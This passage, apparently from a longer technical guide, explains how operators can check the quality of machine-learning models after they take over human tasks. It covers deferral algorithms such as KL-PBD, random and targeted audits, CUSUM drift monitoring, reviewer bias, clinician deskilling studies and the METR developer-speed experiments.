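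Even this doesn't show how people will adapt. If a new spam filter handles 1% of messages, few spammers will study it, so it may do well until the operator extends it to everyone. The operator can increase the share in stages and watch for a decline, or use the filter for one whole region so that people there have a reason to adapt. But one region is only one observation, and people may need months to find a weakness.

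### Where a silent score can be trusted

A model's silent score, measured without anyone using its answers, is the best guide to its performance in use when each case is independent and the model's answer affects neither the outcome nor the next case. Forecasts of hurricane tracks meet these conditions, as do most one-off forecasts that nobody acts on. Reading a mammogram comes close, because the image and the presence of cancer are already fixed before the model runs.

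The model's inputs must also stay the same after the human leaves. A silent model in a hospital may rely on the results of tests a doctor chose to order, or on a note recording the doctor's suspicion. If the model takes over the doctor's work, it may no longer get this information. An operator can check for this reliance by removing the human's contributions from the inputs and scoring the model again.

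If only part of a task meets these conditions, the operator can test the parts separately. The Stockholm results suggest that a hospital can rely on silent results for the model's own readings but needs a randomised trial to measure how radiologists act on them.

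## How can quality be checked after the model takes over?

Once the model has taken over, it answers every case and nobody sees how the human would have done. In some tasks, such as forecasting a hurricane's track, the outcome can be observed anyway, so the operator can keep scoring the model. In tasks such as content moderation, the correct answer came from a person's judgement, so the operator now has review-only feedback and learns whether the model was right only on the cases still sent to a human.

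### Learning from reviewed answers alone

Saketos and colleagues designed the KL-PBD algorithm for this situation. Their model is a language model, and questions wait in a queue for expert review.

The algorithm sorts the model's answers into $K$ confidence levels. In the experiments, the model answers each question 20 times, the system takes the most common answer, and the confidence level depends on how many of the 20 match it. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy. On a set of medical exam questions, one model was right 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed.

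The algorithm therefore has to learn the accuracy at each level from completed reviews. If experts have reviewed $N$ answers at a level and found a share $\hat h$ of them correct, it uses the lowest accuracy $q$ that satisfies

$$N \cdot \text{kl}(\hat h, q) \le \log T + \log\log T,$$

where $\text{kl}(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far apart two success rates are. Before the first review, this lower bound is zero.

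The algorithm defers to an expert when the expected loss from a wrong answer, calculated from the lower bound on the probability that the model's answer is correct, exceeds the loss from a review. The loss from a review includes the expert's time and the delay to later questions in the queue. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a review has a loss of 0.25 and there is no queue, the algorithm defers whenever the lower bound is below 75%. As the queue grows, this threshold falls, so an answer has to be less reliable before the algorithm defers.

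For 100,000 questions, the right-hand side of the formula is about 14. At a level where the model is right 95% of the time, the lower bound passes 75% after about 97 reviews. At a level where it is right 80% of the time, this takes about 2,000, because 80% is harder to distinguish from 75%. The unnecessary reviews add a loss equal to about 19 wrong answers at the first level and 100 at the second.

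Saketos and colleagues measure regret against a rule that knows the accuracy at every level. If each accuracy is at least $\gamma$ away from every threshold this rule uses, regret is at most of order $K\log T/\gamma$. In the worst case, it is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

### How a lucky start can end the reviews

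A simpler rule would use the observed accuracy $\hat h$ without a safety margin, but it can settle permanently on the wrong choice, much as following the leader can under bandit feedback. Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time at some level, so experts should review every answer there. The first reviewed answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and if it is, the rule accepts all later answers at that level without review.

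KL-PBD's pessimism about the model and the optimism of bandit algorithms both favour the choice that provides information when the model's accuracy is uncertain. Under bandit feedback, the operator learns about the model by using it, so it should overestimate an untested model. Under review-only feedback, the operator learns by deferring to experts, so it should underestimate the model. When experts answer immediately, the two calculations are the same, since a low estimate of the model's accuracy is a high estimate of the mistakes that reviews would catch.

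Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exams). The table gives the average regret over 100,000 questions for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, where a wrong answer counts as 1.

| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, with a smaller safety margin | 35 | 108 | 40 |
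| Observed accuracy, no safety margin | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Share of agreeing answers taken as the accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Safety margin, but ignoring the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On NuminaMath, agreement was a good enough guide that a rule which learned nothing about accuracy beat KL-PBD. But that rule's regret grows in proportion to the number of questions, so KL-PBD would overtake it in a longer run. Results for the rule without a safety margin depended heavily on chance. With an even smaller model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 and tended to be highest in the runs with the fewest reviews.

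These tests used the datasets' answer keys in place of experts, so the labels were more reliable than a real operator's would be.

A case the model is uncertain about may still go unreviewed if other cases compete for the reviewers' time. Lykouris and Weng simulated a platform where half of the text posts and 95% of the videos were harmful. Text posts stayed online ten times as long as videos, so a mistake about a text post did more damage. One rule admitted posts for review according to an optimistic estimate of the harm a review could prevent. Reviewers always worked on the longer queue, and the rule admitted so many text posts that their queue was always longer. Reviewers saw none of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrived. The platform left all the videos up because it had no evidence about them.

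This rule counted the benefit of a review for the post itself but ignored what the platform would learn from it about later posts. To fix this, Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for types of post that the platform can't yet classify confidently. It holds at most one post at a time, and reviewers deal with that post first. With this queue, the platform in the simulation soon learned that most videos were harmful.

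### How long a random audit takes

Both methods assume that the model's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. Once KL-PBD's estimate for a level is certain enough, it is unlikely to review that level again, so a later decline could go unnoticed. To detect a decline, the operator has to keep reviewing cases however well the model seems to be doing.

Take an operator that serves 10,000 cases a day and reviews a random 1% of them. It knows the model's accuracy at the time of the switch and wants to detect a drop of $D$. If the accuracy hasn't changed, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of seeing such a drop by luck to $\delta$ once the number of reviews reaches

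$$n = \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2D^2}.$$

For a drop of five percentage points and $\delta = 0.01$, the audit requires about 920 reviews. At 100 reviews a day, it takes a little over nine days. In that time, the model handles about 92,000 cases and gives about 4,600 more wrong answers than it would have before the drop.

As with the test before the switch, a 99% chance of detecting the drop takes four times as many reviews, or about 3,700 over 37 days. A normal approximation gives lower numbers. For a fall from 95% to 90%, it gives about 580 reviews, or six days, instead of 920.

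A small decline can do more damage than a large one because it takes much longer to detect. If the operator reviews a share $s$ of cases, the model gives $\log(1/\delta)/(2Ds)$ extra wrong answers during the audit. If the operator reviews 1% of cases, as before, a drop of one point takes 230 days to detect and causes about 23,000 extra wrong answers, five times as many as the larger drop. Reviewing 10% of cases would cut both figures to a tenth.

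The operator also doesn't know when a decline will start. If the model is right on 95% of cases for 100 days and on 90% for the next nine, its average since the switch falls only to 94.6%. The CUSUM chart, which Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) adapt in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, keeps earlier good days from masking a decline. Each day, it adds up the shortfall from the required standard since each possible starting date and takes the largest total. It raises an alarm when that total exceeds a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare.

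### Choosing which answers to review

A random audit mostly reviews correct answers. If the model gives a confidence score with each answer, the operator can find more mistakes with the same number of reviews by checking the answers with the lowest scores.

Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers a day with low confidence, of which 300 are wrong, and 9,000 with high confidence, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers who check 100 answers at random will find about five mistakes, while those who check 100 low-confidence answers will find about 30. But if they check only low-confidence answers, the operator can't calculate the model's overall accuracy and won't notice when the high-confidence answers get worse.

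A compromise is to review 50 unsure answers and 50 confident ones. As in the inverse-propensity estimator, each mistake is weighted by 20 if the answer was unsure and by 180 if it was confident, which gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of mistakes. Reviewers find about 16 mistakes a day, and the estimate of overall accuracy is slightly more precise than one from 100 random reviews.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights to train a rule that chooses among several experts. For each training example, the algorithm picks one expert at random. It is more likely to request that expert's answer if the rules still under consideration differ on whether to use that expert. The algorithm matched the accuracy of a standard method that asks every expert about every example, while making fewer than 40% as many requests.

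The reviewer may also see the model's answer before forming an opinion. This saves time, but a reviewer who trusts the model may approve its mistakes. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes, so the measured error rate is 4%. If reviewers become less careful and catch only 40%, the model's error rate can double to 10% while the measured rate stays at 4%.

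The operator can prevent this by asking reviewers for their own answer first, as in the Toronto intensive care protocol. It can also insert some answers it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Independent answers take more work, and reviewers still make mistakes. If the model is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no task, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 86% of cases. An operator that treated the reviewer's answers as correct would therefore underestimate the model's accuracy by nine percentage points.

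### Do people lose the skill?

When a reviewer's skill fades, an unchanged model looks worse. If the reviewer's accuracy in the yes-or-no example falls from 90% to 84%, agreement drops by about five points, and the drop appears in the audit as model error. Loss of skill also matters if the operator wants to go back to using people.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced software that points out possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The researchers studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop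 of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The Hospitalist reports that, after the software was introduced, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, so doctors can't have saved the patients with the most polyps for the software. But the patients in the earlier and later periods may have differed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal changes and other trends as possible explanations. The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good three months. The review found no other direct evidence that exposure to AI reduces doctors' unaided skill.

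A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's change from the first period to the last was statistically significant.

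Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of attention could have disappeared. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. All the doctors went through the three periods in the same order, so ordinary changes in skill over time could have hidden an effect.

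A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without the software did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, though Pedersen and colleagues note that learning over such a long period makes the result hard to interpret.

All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, so the studies provide little evidence about people who stop doing a task altogether, as they might if a model fully replaced them.

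If skill does fade, the choice of baseline matters. Suppose doctors at a centre like the Polish ones find adenomas in 26% of colonoscopies with the software. That is 3.6 percentage points higher than they now achieve without it, but 2.4 points lower than they achieved before the centre introduced it. The first comparison helps the centre decide whether to keep using the software, but the centre needs its old records to judge whether introducing it was a good idea.

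### When nobody wants to work without AI

The human alternative can also disappear because people refuse to provide it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when measuring how much AI tools speed up experienced software developers. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

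METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Holding back tasks biases the result. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the experiment measures a saving of only 17%.

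Enthusiasm for AI may not be the only cause, because METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR suggests running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more developers might then refuse to take part.

These developers were using AI as a tool, and the tools date from 2025, so the measured speeds are out of date. But an operator that has replaced its staff may have the same difficulty recruiting people for a comparison. Even people who agree to take part may quietly use a model. If they use it on a fifth of the cases assigned to them, a true difference of five points between human and model will be measured as four.

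### Outcomes that the model has changed

The model may influence outcomes even when the operator sees all of them. Feng and colleagues study a model that predicts which hospital patients will return unexpectedly within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and can book a follow-up appointment. If the appointment keeps the patient healthy, a correct warning looks like a false alarm, as it could in the Toronto protocol.

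Suppose the model flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would return if they weren't given an appointment, so its warnings are right half the time. Clinicians book appointments for the 150 patients with the highest scores. This group includes 90 of the 100 who would return, and the appointments prevent half of those returns. In total, 55 of the 200 flagged patients come back, and the model seems to be right only 27.5% of the time. Leaving out everyone who had an appointment makes the error worse. Only 10 of the remaining 50 return, which is 20%, because clinicians have already picked out the patients most at risk.

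The apparent accuracy therefore depends on how clinicians respond. If they stopped trusting the model and booked no appointments, the apparent accuracy of its warnings would rise from 27.5% to 50% although the model had not changed. The label can also depend on the model. Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model once rated that patient as high-risk.

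One remedy is to assign appointments at random with known probabilities and apply the inverse-propensity estimator. Another is to estimate the probabilities from clinicians' ordinary decisions, which again requires complete records and overlap. Overlap shrinks as the model improves, because clinicians may then book appointments for nearly all high-risk patients.

Feng and colleagues compared six monitoring methods in simulations. Each method used either randomised or ordinary decisions to check one of three things: the model's average accuracy, its accuracy within groups of patients, or whether its predicted risks were too extreme for any group. A seventh method did not account for the model's influence. It raised the alarm fastest when risks changed for all patients, partly because the appointments had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy, but it was among the slowest in other settings.

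Among the six methods that allowed for the model's influence, checking for extreme predictions detected changes most reliably. Randomised decisions sped up detection only when the change affected outcomes with an appointment. When the change affected outcomes without an appointment, randomising slowed detection, because clinicians' own decisions left more patients without one and so produced more relevant data. The main benefit of randomising is that the operator no longer has to assume that the records are complete.

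### Keeping some cases for people

The operator can also reserve a random share of cases for people to handle without the model. These cases show how well people do now, and the model can't have influenced their outcomes.

Suppose the operator with 10,000 cases a day reserves 1% of them for people, and the model is right five percentage points more often than people are. Each day the operator then gets about five fewer correct answers and pays wages for 100 cases. After about nine days, people have handled about 920 cases, and the operator has lost about 46 correct answers. If outcomes are visible on all cases, the model's average accuracy is known almost exactly by then, so the audit formula applies and the operator can detect a five-point difference.

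If the outcome doesn't depend on whose answer users get, the operator can avoid even this loss by giving them the model's answers on the reserved cases too.

As the model's lead grows, the operator needs fewer reserved cases to confirm it. Detecting a 20-point lead takes only about 58 cases and loses about 12 correct answers. The operator can then reserve fewer cases, but if it stops reserving them altogether, it won't notice when the model falls behind.

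An operator may also give up on people too early. Montreuil and colleagues study a system that pays for each expert answer it sees. An expert who always forecasts temperatures that are too high can be very useful once the system has learned to correct the bias. While it is still learning, the corrected forecasts may look too poor to be worth the price. If the system stops buying them, it never collects the data to finish the correction. The algorithm that Montreuil and colleagues propose therefore allows for the unfinished correction when it estimates what an expert's answers could be worth.

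Reserving a small share of cases for people may not keep many of them in practice. If people handle 100 of 10,000 daily cases, 50 people can do two each, or two people can do 50 each. The second arrangement gives each person more practice, but the results then describe only those two people. If the model suddenly fails, a staff that handles 100 cases a day cannot take over the other 9,900.
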